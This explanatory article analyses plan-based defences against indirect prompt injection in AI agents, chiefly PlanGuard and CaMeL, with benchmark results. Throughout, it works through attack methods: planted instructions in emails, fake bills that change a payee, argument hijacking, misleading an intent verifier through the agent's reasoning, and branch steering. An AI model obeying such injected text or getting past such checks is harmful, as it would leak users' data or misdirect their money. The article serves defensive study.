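# Reference plans made without sight of untrusted data, as a defence against prompt injection

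## How agents are hijacked by what they read, and what a plan made beforehand can do

A reference plan states what an AI agent should do for its user, and a separate language model writes it from the user's request alone. The plan is a defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file so that an agent that reads them will follow them. The agent usually cannot avoid reading such text, because its job requires it. Comparing the agent's actions with a plan the attacker could not influence is meant to show when the agent has strayed from what the user wanted.

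An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or move money. The user writes a request, and the model answers with a tool call (also called an action), which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then produces its next call, or a final answer if the task is done. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, adds two optional steps to this loop, fetching background documents and reasoning in writing before a call.

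That growing text makes agents vulnerable. A conventional program has separate interfaces for different inputs, but an agent, as Wang and colleagues describe it, keeps the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned in a single context. Only textual markers separate them, and the model processes the whole as one sequence. It can therefore treat a sentence in a tool output as an order from the user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in what they read, but that they cannot reliably tell whose instructions those are. If an assistant has access to a mailbox, for example, anyone who knows the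 address can write to it and ask it to forward the owner's password-reset emails.

Emails, documents and code repositories all expose agents to such attacks, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public competition. The team includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, two government institutes and the security company Gray Swan. Such material is called untrusted data, which means anything a tool returns that someone other than the user or the operator may have written. A hotel review counts, even if the hotel's website is respectable.

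Training has made recent models much harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, reports an estimated 8.5% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan selected the 1,810 attacks used in the test. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks.

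Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from the same month, reports that 2.64% of attacks succeeded without safeguards when the model worked in a web browser. None succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards, which combine detectors that inspect tool outputs with a classifier that vets the agent's tool calls. On coding tasks, Gray Swan ran a much stronger automated attacker, which it had trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, with 200 attempts at each. This attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the detectors and 12.80% with them. All the successes behind the higher figure came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which a separate cybersecurity filter had diverted about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 resisted in all 2,826 requests that it answered itself. The diverted requests are still part of the risk, because a user gets whichever model answers.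 Anthropic calls the set-up highly permissive, since a real attacker seldom knows the target deployment or gets hundreds of tries at it.

Willison regards a 95% catch rate as a failing grade in web security. An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a defender wants protection that does not depend on how cleverly the attacker writes.

### The isolation argument

Most defences work on the text the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that screen this text and prompts that distinguish data from instructions. Other defences restrict what the agent may do. Ma and colleagues point out that these don't need to recognise an injection, but they do need a clean specification of the actions the user intended. A reference plan is one way to get that specification. It is written by an isolated planner, a model that works in a clean context, meaning that its input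 contains no untrusted data.

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, state the reasoning in a compact form. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The planner receives the user's request and the tool definitions (short descriptions of what each tool does and which arguments it takes), and nothing else.
2. The attacker can write only to what the tools return.
3. So nothing the attacker writes can change the plan.
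4. The agent does read what the tools return. If it then attempts an action that the plan does not contain, that is evidence of hijacking.

In Gong and Deng's notation the plan is S = P(I, T), where P is the planner, I the request and T the set of tools. The external content, C, is not one of the planner's inputs. Replacing a harmless email with a poisoned one therefore doesn't change what the planner receives, and any difference between two runs of the planner comes from the model's own randomness. Gong and Deng call it "mathematically impossible" for injected text to influence the plan, and they are correct if the first two steps hold.

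The fourth step is weaker than the other three. An agent can depart from a plan because an attacker has redirected it, but also because the planner forgot something or the agent found another good way to do the task. A departure is stronger evidence of an attack when harmless runs rarely depart. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers hijack one run in a thousand, that every hijacked run departs from its plan, and that 5% of harmless runs do too. Then only about one departure in fifty results from a hijacking. A system that blocked every departure would stop all the attacks in this example, but it would also interrupt one harmless run in twenty.

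Agreement with the plan also doesn't prove that an agent hasn't been hijacked. Gong and Deng distinguish attacks that make the agent call a tool the user didn't intend from attacks that keep the right tool but change its arguments. If the user asks for a summary of an email and the agent tries to send one, comparing its actions with the plan reveals the attack, because the plan doesn't include sending. If the user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder and it tries to delete a system folder instead, the tool matches the plan, so the comparison reveals the attack only if the plan also names the folder.

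The argument also needs four assumptions, and ordinary use can break any of them.

The most basic assumption is that the user's request is honest. Gong and Deng treat the user's instruction as the "absolute root of trust", and Ma and colleagues place the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads, with the user on the trusted side. Yet a user who pastes a stranger's email into the request puts untrusted data into the context that was meant to exclude it, probably without noticing.

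The tool definitions must also be trustworthy, because the planner reads them. That is a fair assumption when one company writes all the tools, but a less safe one under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, which Willison criticises for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. If a tool supplier is the attacker, step 2 is false.

Isolating the planner from untrusted data guarantees that the attacker did not write the plan, but the plan may still be bad. If the planner lists too many actions, an attacker can exploit the unnecessary ones. If it lists too few, the defence interferes with the user's task.

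Finally, a checker has to compare the agent's actions with the plan, and the attacker must not be able to manipulate it. A rule that looks up tool names in a list meets this requirement, but it cannot judge whether two differently worded arguments mean the same thing, so designers tend to use another language model for that. If that model's input includes the untrusted data, or anything the agent wrote after reading it, the attacker can try to manipulate the checker, even though the planner never saw the data.

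Even with all four in place, the protection covers only the agent's actions. Gong and Deng do not address attacks that only change what the agent tells its user. If a planted falsehood ends up in a summary, a plan of permitted actions would not catch it, because it involves no unexpected tool call.

### What the planner cannot know

Keeping untrusted data from the planner keeps out planted instructions, but also every fact the agent will learn along the way, and many requests make no sense without those facts.

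Take the request "Pay the bill in the email". An isolated planner can work out that the agent should read an email and then make a payment. It cannot determine whom to pay or how much, since both are in the email. If the checker accepts any payee, an attacker who gets a false bill into the mailbox receives the money through an action that matches the plan. If the planner guesses at a payee, the legitimate payment will fail the check. The false bill need not contain any instruction to the agent. It only has to state a wrong account number, because isolating the planner does not ensure that the facts in an email are true.

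The plan is still useful. It contains one payment and no outgoing messages, so an attacker who wants the user's password-reset emails doesn't get them.

How much a planner can foresee depends on how much the user has said. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three grades, which the table below illustrates with variations on the bill example.

| Grade of request | Example | What the planner can write down | What only the email can supply |
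|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified: the user states the action and its arguments | "Pay Northside Water $84" | The payment, with payee and amount | Nothing |
| Parameter-open: the user states the action only | "Pay the bill in the email" | Reading the email, then one payment | Payee and amount |
| Action-open: the user states neither | "Do what my landlord's email asks" | Reading the email | The action and all its arguments |

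The isolation argument barely applies to an action-open request, because the user has told the agent to take its orders from an email, and an injected order is one more order in an email. AutoDojo measures how risk grows as requests become less precise. Ma and colleagues add that typical use falls into the two less precise grades, because people delegate to an agent to avoid spelling out every detail.

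Researchers disagree about how serious this limitation is, as their assumptions show. Gong and Deng assume in their model that external content should not influence the agent's decisions when nobody is attacking. That fits a fully specified payment, but not the tasks that Wang and colleagues call context-dependent, where the agent is allowed to let what it reads determine what it does, as when it follows a configuration file or acts on a condition. A planner can still anticipate some of these tasks. For "pay the bill if it is under $100, otherwise ask me", it can write down both branches without knowing which one will apply. But for "set up this project according to its instructions file", it can write down very little, because the list of actions is in the file.

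How the system uses the plan also matters. One option is to let the agent work as usual and read everything, but check each tool call against the plan before it runs. PlanGuard, for example, checks each action against a list made from the request alone. An attacker may well redirect the agent, so the defence depends on catching the resulting action. The other option is to execute the plan itself. CaMeL turns the request into a program and runs only that program, so no model that has read the email chooses the next tool.

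Two terms from programming help distinguish the options. Control flow is which tools the system calls and in what order, and data flow is which values it passes to them. Executing the plan fixes the control flow before the first email arrives. But the payee in the bill example still comes from the email, so the data flow needs its own protection. Executing the plan also makes the system rigid, because no freely working agent is there to improvise if the plan is wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that designs which separate control from data can badly reduce what an agent gets done on complex tasks.

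### Measures and benchmarks

The usual measure of security is the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is carried out. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In Anthropic's browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, or 2.64%. Those attempts were spread over 110 scenarios, ten for each, and at least one succeeded in 10 of the scenarios, or about 9%.

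An agent that refuses to call any tool has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also measure utility. Clean utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and attacked utility is the share it completes during an attack. Attacked utility can be low even when the defence works, because a system that blocks the attacker's action may also abandon the user's task. For defences that check actions, Gong and Deng also report a false positive rate, which is how often the check flags harmless behaviour.

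Research in this area often uses two collections of test cases, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases built from 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools. Its attacks aim either to cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, or to steal data. Ma and colleagues note that it gives the agent prepared inputs rather than running a full task from beginning to end. AgentDojo runs full tasks in a simulated environment that changes as the agent calls its tools. Its attack texts are fixed and written by hand, so a good score shows resistance to those texts but is weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

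Wang and colleagues also object that existing benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. On such tasks a defence such as a plan made beforehand loses little by shutting out what the agent reads, so its utility score will be higher than it would be on a request like "Pay the bill in the email".

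## PlanGuard checks each action against a list made from the request alone

Gong and Deng's PlanGuard adds three components to an ordinary agent: an isolated planner that lists the actions the request calls for, fixed rules that compare each call the agent makes with the list, and a language model that decides the cases the rules can't settle. None of them needs training, so a developer can add PlanGuard to an existing agent.

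### The list and the checks

The planner runs once, when the request arrives, and its output is a set of actions:

S_ref = P(I, T) = {a₁, a₂, …, aₖ}, where k ≥ 0

As before, the planner P receives only the request I and the tool definitions T. Each action in the reference set S_ref is a pair (t, v), where t is a tool's name and v its arguments. For example, the planner lists "pay Northside Water $84" rather than just "make a payment". If the request needs no tools, S_ref is empty, and PlanGuard blocks every tool call the agent attempts.

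PlanGuard stores the allowed actions as a set, which doesn't record their order or how often each may occur. Its algorithm also doesn't consider the calls it has already approved, so an agent that makes a listed payment twice passes the check both times. A dishonest payee might exploit this.

When the agent proposes an action, PlanGuard intercepts it, along with the reasoning the agent wrote before the call, and applies three checks in order:

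1. If the action is identical to an entry in the list, in both tool name and arguments, it runs.
2. If the tool's name appears nowhere in the list, PlanGuard blocks the action.
3. If the tool is on the list but the arguments match none of its entries, PlanGuard holds the action while a language model, the intent verifier, judges whether it fits what the user wanted. The verifier returns true or false, and the action runs or not accordingly.

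The first two checks compare strings, so they give the same answer every time. The third is needed because language models can write the same value in different ways. In Gong and Deng's example, the planner writes a date as "last_week" and the agent writes "lastweek". A tool would treat the two alike, but a string comparison would reject the call.

The second check stops what Gong and Deng call unauthorised tool invocation, in which the agent calls a tool the request doesn't need. In argument hijacking, the agent calls the right tool with arguments that serve the attacker, so the call always passes the tool-name check and only the intent verifier can stop it.

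### Three actions worked through by hand

Suppose the user writes, "Read the latest email from Northside Water, then pay them $84." The agent has tools for reading email, sending email and paying. The planner lists two actions: read the latest email from Northside Water, and pay Northside Water $84. The email contains a planted instruction. The table shows what happens to three actions the agent might then propose.

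| Proposed action | Identical to an entry? | Tool on the list? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Northside Water $84 | Yes | Yes | It runs |
| Send the user's password-reset email to a stranger | No | No | PlanGuard blocks it |
| Pay J. Smith $84 | No | Yes | The intent verifier decides |

PlanGuard doesn't have to make a judgement about the payment to Northside Water or the outgoing email. If the tool for sending email isn't on the list, the agent can't send one, however well the attacker writes.

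The payment to J. Smith should also fail, because the verifier receives the user's request, which names somebody else. A payment to "Northside Water Ltd" would reach the verifier the same way, but should probably go through. A payment to a fraudster's account in the name of "Northside Water Services" would be harder to judge, because the verifier can compare the names but has no information about who owns the accounts.

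### Results on InjecAgent

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the planner and the verifier. They call the method model-agnostic, though they tried only this model. They also told the agent in its system prompt that it must carry out any command it found in a tool's output. Modern models refuse many injections on their own, and those refusals would have hidden how much PlanGuard contributed.

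The order to obey made the agent unusually vulnerable. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, with no defence and no such order, had an attack success rate of 8.3% on InjecAgent's basic attacks and 3.8% on a version meant to be stronger. Differences between the models must explain some of the gap between these rates and the ones below. But the agent in PlanGuard's test was trying to carry out the attacks, so its own caution can explain little of PlanGuard's score.

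| Measure | Direct harm | Data stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 56.90% | 88.67% |
| Attack success, fixed rules only | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, rules and intent verifier | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms, fixed rules only | 27.00% | 38.01% |
| False alarms, rules and intent verifier | 0.97% | 3.28% |

Even when told to obey, the agent resisted attacks that did direct harm more often than attacks that stole data. Gong and Deng attribute this to safety training, which makes a model less likely to transfer money or unlock a door than to search a mailbox. In the original *InjecAgent* experiments, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) also found that agents usually fetched private data more readily than they did direct harm, and that they nearly always sent the data on once they had it.

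With its fixed rules alone and no verifier, PlanGuard blocks every action that doesn't exactly match the list. This stopped every attack, but it also raised false alarms in more than a quarter of the harmless runs in the direct-harm category and more than a third of those in the data-stealing category, which few users would put up with. Adding the verifier removed nearly all of these false alarms.

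It did so by releasing actions that the fixed rules would have blocked. Releasing actions can only raise the attack success rate or leave it unchanged, and here it was unchanged. The verifier makes PlanGuard usable but adds some risk, which depends on the judgement of a language model. Only the fixed rules fit Gong and Deng's description of PlanGuard as a "deterministic firewall", and those rules were not practical on their own.

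PlanGuard makes one extra model call per request for the planner, and another for every action whose arguments don't match. Gong and Deng give no timings, but they suggest that small specialised models could do both jobs.

#### The overall false-alarm rate

The paper's overall figures for the two measures don't come from the same calculation. The overall attack success rate without a defence, 72.8%, is the plain mean of 56.90% and 88.67%. The overall false-alarm rate is 1.49%, but the plain mean of 0.97% and 3.28% is about 2.1%. Weighting the subsets by size (510 direct-harm cases and 544 data-stealing cases) doesn't give 1.49% either, but about 2.2%.

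A false-alarm rate of 1.49% requires direct-harm runs to make up about 77% of the runs counted. Gong and Deng do not publish the counts, but they may have looked for false alarms only in runs where the injection failed to hijack the agent, which would fit this share well. The attack success rates imply about 220 such runs for direct harm and 62 for data stealing, so direct harm would account for 78% of them and the pooled false-alarm rate would be about 1.48%.

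This is a reconstruction from the published percentages and may be wrong. If it is right, the 3.28% for data stealing comes from two false alarms in about 60 runs, and one more would have raised it to almost 5%. The low false-alarm rates would then be encouraging but imprecise.

InjecAgent also doesn't measure utility, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out, so it can't show how much a defence interferes with users' work. Each of its user requests needs only one tool, and a planner that does well on these might still leave out a necessary step in a task with ten steps.

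### How much of the zero is structural

Gong and Deng call the 0% "expected and structural". They argue that no action can deviate from the user's intent because the planner never reads the poisoned text. That doesn't follow, because isolation guarantees only that the attacker did not influence the list. An attack could still succeed through a tool that the list includes.

InjecAgent makes both conditions easy to meet. All 17 of its user requests are to look something up, such as reviews of a dentist or a note about a budget. Zhan and colleagues paired each request with each of 62 attacks, which they define as attempts to make the agent use *other* tools. Thirty of the attacks do direct harm, and the other 32 fetch private data and email it to the attacker. A correct list for any of the 17 requests contains one tool for retrieving information, and every attack requires a tool that is not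 on that list.

The planner's choice may have been even easier. In the original experiments, Zhan and colleagues showed the agent only the tools involved in each case. If Gong and Deng did the same, the planner had to pick the tool the user's request needed from two or three options.

Checking tool names is therefore enough to stop InjecAgent's attacks, which also explains why the fixed rules scored zero without the verifier. The benchmark leaves argument hijacking almost entirely untested. A hijacked argument would show up in a second call to the user's tool, but Zhan and colleagues treat output with such a call as invalid and exclude it from their main success rate. The verifier would rarely have had a malicious action to judge in these attacks, so its score is little evidence that it would catch a changed payee.

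A low attack success rate on InjecAgent is not hard to achieve, either. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced attack success against GPT-4o to 1.0% on the basic attacks by repeating the user's request after the tool output, and to 0.3% by using a model to remove suspicious text from tool outputs. They consider the attacks "overly simplistic" and advise against using InjecAgent in future security evaluations. PlanGuard's test was harder because its agent was told to obey injected instructions and theirs was not. But that made the attacks more likely to succeed without making them more varied.

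By design, PlanGuard cannot run a tool that isn't on the list, whatever the email contains and however often the attacker tries. This part of the result will hold on any benchmark, and it answers Willison's complaint about defences that catch 95% of attacks. It does not cover attacks that use listed tools.

#### Attacks that stay within the plan

A team at Amazon has since built a benchmark from the attacks that InjecAgent leaves out. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), the attacker corrupts the task the agent is already doing instead of giving it a new one, usually by changing a value in a call the task requires. The 90 cases cover office work, software maintenance and disputes between buyers and sellers. In one, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. If the attack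 works, the buyer gets $1,074.99 instead of the $899.99 authorised in the record.

Across five models without a defence, these attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs. Progent, which checks tool calls against rules that a language model writes for the task, lowered this only to 15.4%. It also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 95.3% to 74.9%. DRIFT is closer to PlanGuard, since it checks calls against a planned sequence of tools and a checklist of arguments, but it also removes suspicious text from tool outputs. Removing this text alone lowered the attack success rate to 6.6%. With the plan and checklist added, the rate was 7.0%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 98.0% to 88.9%.

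Zhang and colleagues then traced a subset of the runs with two of the models, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to see where the defences had intervened. The agents issued 173 harmful calls under DRIFT and Progent combined, and the two systems blocked 11 of them. Rules about arguments accounted for all 11 blocks. Checks on the tool's name or its place in the plan blocked no harmful calls, as one would expect when the attacker uses only tools the task needs.

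Zhang and colleagues did not test PlanGuard, which might do better because its intent verifier is more flexible than a fixed checklist. The refund would still be difficult to check, because the request specifies where to find the right amount without stating it, and the verifier doesn't receive the order record. The verifier would have to use the request, the list, the proposed refund and the agent's explanation to decide whether $1,074.99 is reasonable.

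### How untrusted data reaches the intent verifier

That explanation is a weak point in the design. In Gong and Deng's notation, the verdict is

V = M(I, S_ref, a_act, r_act)

where M is the verifier's model, a_act the proposed action and r_act the reasoning the agent wrote before it. The request I and the list S_ref are clean. The action and the reasoning are not, because the agent produced both after reading untrusted data. Words from a poisoned email can reach the verifier inside an argument that the agent has copied, or in reasoning that repeats or paraphrases what the email said.

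Injected text can mislead the verifier through the agent's reasoning, even if none of the text is aimed at the verifier. If an email leads the agent to conclude that Northside Water has changed its bank account, the agent's reasoning will present the change as fact. The verifier then receives an unfamiliar account number with a sensible explanation for it. The reasoning contains nothing suspicious because it accurately reflects the agent's mistaken conclusion.

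Gong and Deng raise much the same objection to a rival defence, which has the agent analyse its own intent before it acts. They argue that if contaminated context has taken over the model, its reasoning "is likely to be manipulated as well". PlanGuard's verifier is less exposed because it is a separate model call and never receives the email itself, but it does receive the agent's reasoning, which is what they distrust in the rival defence.

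The PlanGuard paper considers only one attack by an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows how PlanGuard works. In this attack, the attacker tries to get text addressed to the verifier into a tool's arguments. The paper expects two obstacles. The attacker would have to make the agent reproduce a complicated text exactly, inside one particular argument. Tools also check the format of what they receive, so a paragraph in a field meant for a date or an amount would usually cause an error before the verifier received the call. The paper concludes that PlanGuard is robust even against an attacker who knows the whole design, but it reports no experiment that tests this.

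The format argument is reasonable for dates, amounts and account numbers, but not for the body of an email or the text of a note, where a paragraph is valid input. The agent's reasoning is also free text, and no tool checks its format. A wrong account number is still well-formed, so an attacker who only wants to change the payee meets neither obstacle.

The obvious remedy is to withhold the agent's reasoning from the checker. Anthropic does this with a classifier that vets its agent's tool calls. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the calls. Software strips out the tool outputs and everything else the agent wrote, which makes the classifier "reasoning-blind by design", so a persuasive explanation can't affect it. It still receives each call's arguments, because it needs them to check the call. Withholding the reasoning also removes the agent's honest explanations, which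 may be the only sign that an odd-looking argument is legitimate.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead gives its judge more to read. The judge, a language model, handles only the calls that simpler checks leave undecided. It receives the source of each argument and, if an argument came from untrusted text, a short excerpt of that text. Markers identify the excerpt as data, and the judge is instructed to treat any command inside it as a sign of attack. It then decides whether the argument came from content that is normal for the source, such as a reviewer's opinion in a review, or from a passage that doesn't belong there.

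PlanGuard's verifier falls between the two. It sees the agent's account of the untrusted data, but not the data itself or any label of origin, so the attacker can influence it and it cannot check what the email said. Of the two remedies, withholding the reasoning would be the simpler change to PlanGuard. It would probably bring back some false alarms, but nobody has measured how many, because the published comparison removes the whole verifier rather than one of its inputs.

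### The payee that only the email contains

Gong and Deng concede that PlanGuard has a gap when the request depends on information the planner cannot see, as in "Pay the bill in the email". The rules still block any tool the task doesn't need. But the planner can't see who the payee is, so whatever it writes there won't match a real payment. The exact-match check, which settles the easy cases when the user names the payee, can't settle any here, and every payment will go to the intent verifier.

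Suppose the mailbox contains a genuine bill. The verifier receives a proposed payment of $84 to an account, along with the reasoning that this is the account on the bill. A fake bill would change the account number but not the reasoning. Neither the request nor the list shows which number is correct. A better model would not solve this, because the verifier's input lacks the information it needs.

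The false bill may not count as a prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues class planted content as a prompt injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. By asking the agent to pay the bill in the email, the user has made that email the authority on whom to pay. A wrong account number in it would then be misinformation, which they say ordinarily takes independent evidence to detect. The account the user paid last month would be such evidence, but PlanGuard's verifier has no input for it.

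If the number comes from some other message that the agent read, the attack is an injection by the same definition. Gong and Deng propose, as future work, extracting the missing values with fixed rules, which would be more useful here. A rule that copies the account number from the bill cannot follow instructions, so text elsewhere in the mailbox could not make it use a different number. If the bill itself contained a false number, the rule would still copy it.

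Such a rule also works only if the list has an entry to fill. SIEVE marks in the plan which parts the system must fill in later. But if the request is "Do what my landlord's email asks", the planner cannot even name the tool, so PlanGuard's second check would block the action the user wanted. AgentDyn and ActGuard examine this problem with tasks that nobody can plan in full beforehand.

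## CaMeL turns the request into a program and runs only that program

PlanGuard lets the agent read a poisoned email and choose its next action, then tries to stop bad choices. In CaMeL, a model that never sees the email writes a complete program from the user's request, and ordinary software runs it line by line, so no agent chooses actions after reading the email. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper.

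### From two models to a program

The idea goes back to a blog post by Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads untrusted data. The quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools, and Willison assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between them and stores the results under variable names. The privileged model sees only these names, so it can have an email summarised without reading the email or the summary. It has the controller fetch the email and store it as VAR1, get a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model and store that as VAR2, and then display VAR2 to the user.

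As the one exception, Willison allowed the quarantined model to report a category from a fixed list, because software can check that the answer is on the list. This check keeps instructions out, but an attacker might still make the model choose the wrong category.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a larger flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and text injected there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

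Plans protect the values that the user supplied, even in designs simpler than CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises a catalogue of defences that researchers published a few months after CaMeL. In the catalogue's plan-then-execute pattern, an agent commits to its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", it plans to read the calendar and then email John Doe. A poisoned calendar entry can corrupt the body of the email but can't change the recipient. The catalogue lists CaMeL under a separate pattern, code-then-execute, in which the plan is a program that specifies how each result feeds into later calls. This lets software track the data as well as the calls.

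### The bill as a program

Suppose the user writes, "Pay the bill in the email from Northside Water if it's under $100, otherwise ask me." CaMeL handles the request in five steps, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes with a similar example:

1. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter built for CaMeL runs the program.
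3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and values computed from untrusted data count as untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy to the labels. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

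The program might look like this:

```
1  email   = get_latest_email(sender="Northside Water")
2  account = query_quarantined_llm("Find the account to pay in [email]", output_schema=AccountNumber)
3  amount  = query_quarantined_llm("Find the amount due in [email]", output_schema=Dollars)
4  if amount < 100:
5      make_payment(account, amount)
6  else:
7      ask_user("Pay this bill?", account, amount)
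```

Now suppose a fraudster gets a false bill into the mailbox and the program retrieves it.

| Line | What the program fixes | What the false bill can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool and the sender to search for | The text that comes back |
| 2 and 3 | The questions and the type of each answer | The answers |
| 4 | The $100 limit and what happens on either side of it | Which side the program takes |
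| 5 | A single payment | The account, and any amount under $100 |
| 7 | That the user decides | The account and amount the user is asked about |

The fraudster can't exceed the $100 limit because line 4 checks the same value that line 5 pays. If the condition were "if the email says my landlord has approved it", the fraudster could supply the approval and ask for any amount.

Without a policy, the program would pay the false bill if the amount were small enough. In Willison's example, the policy lets the program send email to known addresses and requires the user's approval for any others. A similar policy could allow payments to saved payees and require approval for new accounts. This would use evidence that PlanGuard's verifier doesn't have, but the user would still have to work out whether a new account is genuine.

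Somebody must also write and maintain these policies. If they are strict, users face frequent questions and may start approving everything. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

### What running the plan gains

Unlike PlanGuard's agent, the model that reads the email in CaMeL can't propose actions. The program above contains no line that sends email, so no email goes out. CaMeL doesn't compare two versions of a call, so it has no intent verifier for the attacker to mislead and raises no false alarm when two models write the same date differently. The program also fixes how often each call runs. Line 5 can run only once per execution, whereas PlanGuard's list would approve the same payment twice.

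*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines how often writing the program beforehand should be enough to stop an attack on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. It pairs each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks, giving 144 pairs. In 97 of them, that should be enough, because the attacker needs a call that no sensible program for the user's task would contain. In the other 47, the program may already contain what the attacker needs, such as a payment, so the defence has to control the values.

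When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies, though, two attacks from the supposedly easy group succeeded. In both, the agent's task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't know the instructions in advance, so it wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named. The attacker couldn't change this program but didn't need to, because instructions in the file could already make it call any tool.

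Running a fixed program also makes the system brittle. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a harmless error, such as missing software, can break the plan. AgentDyn and ActGuard both test plans on tasks that nobody can fully foresee.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Two injections in their evaluation still counted as successful, and Garby and colleagues explain both. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's threat model excludes that case. The other counted as successful because of a flaw in the scoring. The agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo treated the quoted text as proof that the attack had worked.

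I would be wary of reading much more into the original result than that, if only because the benchmark suits CaMeL.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the programs CaMeL wrote for AgentDojo averaged only 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or policy. AgentDojo's attacks were also fixed texts. Ma and colleagues have since retested CaMeL in AutoDojo, which measures how risk grows as requests become less specific.

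Later reruns confirm the security result but make the cost look high. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack that Garby and colleagues ran on the banking tasks, but it completed only 18 of 48 harmless runs (37.5%) with each of two models. Turning the policies off roughly doubled the share of completed tasks and let some attacks through. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo:

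| Measure | CaMeL in the rerun |
|---|---|
| Attack success | 0 of 629 (0%) |
| Clean utility | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Attacked utility | 195 of 629 (31.0%) |

These figures depend on the test set-up as well as CaMeL's design. The planner has to write code that unpacks a tool's output before that output is available, so it needs an exact description of the format. Debenedetti and colleagues added such descriptions to AgentDojo's tools for their own evaluation. A rerun with a weaker planner or poorer descriptions would probably complete fewer tasks, even with the same security mechanism.

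Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. If a program changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter labels the variable only when that branch runs. When the program skips the branch, the variable's unchanged value has no label but can still reveal the secret. The other gap is in the software outside the interpreter that restarts failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Better engineering could close these gaps, but CaMeL came without a proof that there are no others. PlanTERS proves what a fixed plan does and does not guarantee.

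### Steering the program down a planned branch

An attacker who can't add a line to the program may still influence which lines run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker manipulates something the program observes so that it takes a branch that was already in the plan but suits the attacker. The injected content doesn't need to contain an instruction. In the bill example the damage is small, because the branches lead only to a payment under $100 or a question to the user. If the user had asked the agent to pay final demands at once and hold other bills until Friday, the fraudster could decide when the money left.

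The problem is much worse for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for these agents as CaMeL-NOVA, whose programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches. About half of a typical plan was fallbacks that didn't run. The system retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. But its many branches relied on a quarantined model's reading of the screen, so a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement could lead the agent to a malicious site.

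Policies are also harder to apply here because the same click can open a preview or confirm a transfer, depending on the page, whereas a call to a payment tool is clearly a payment. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's data policies.

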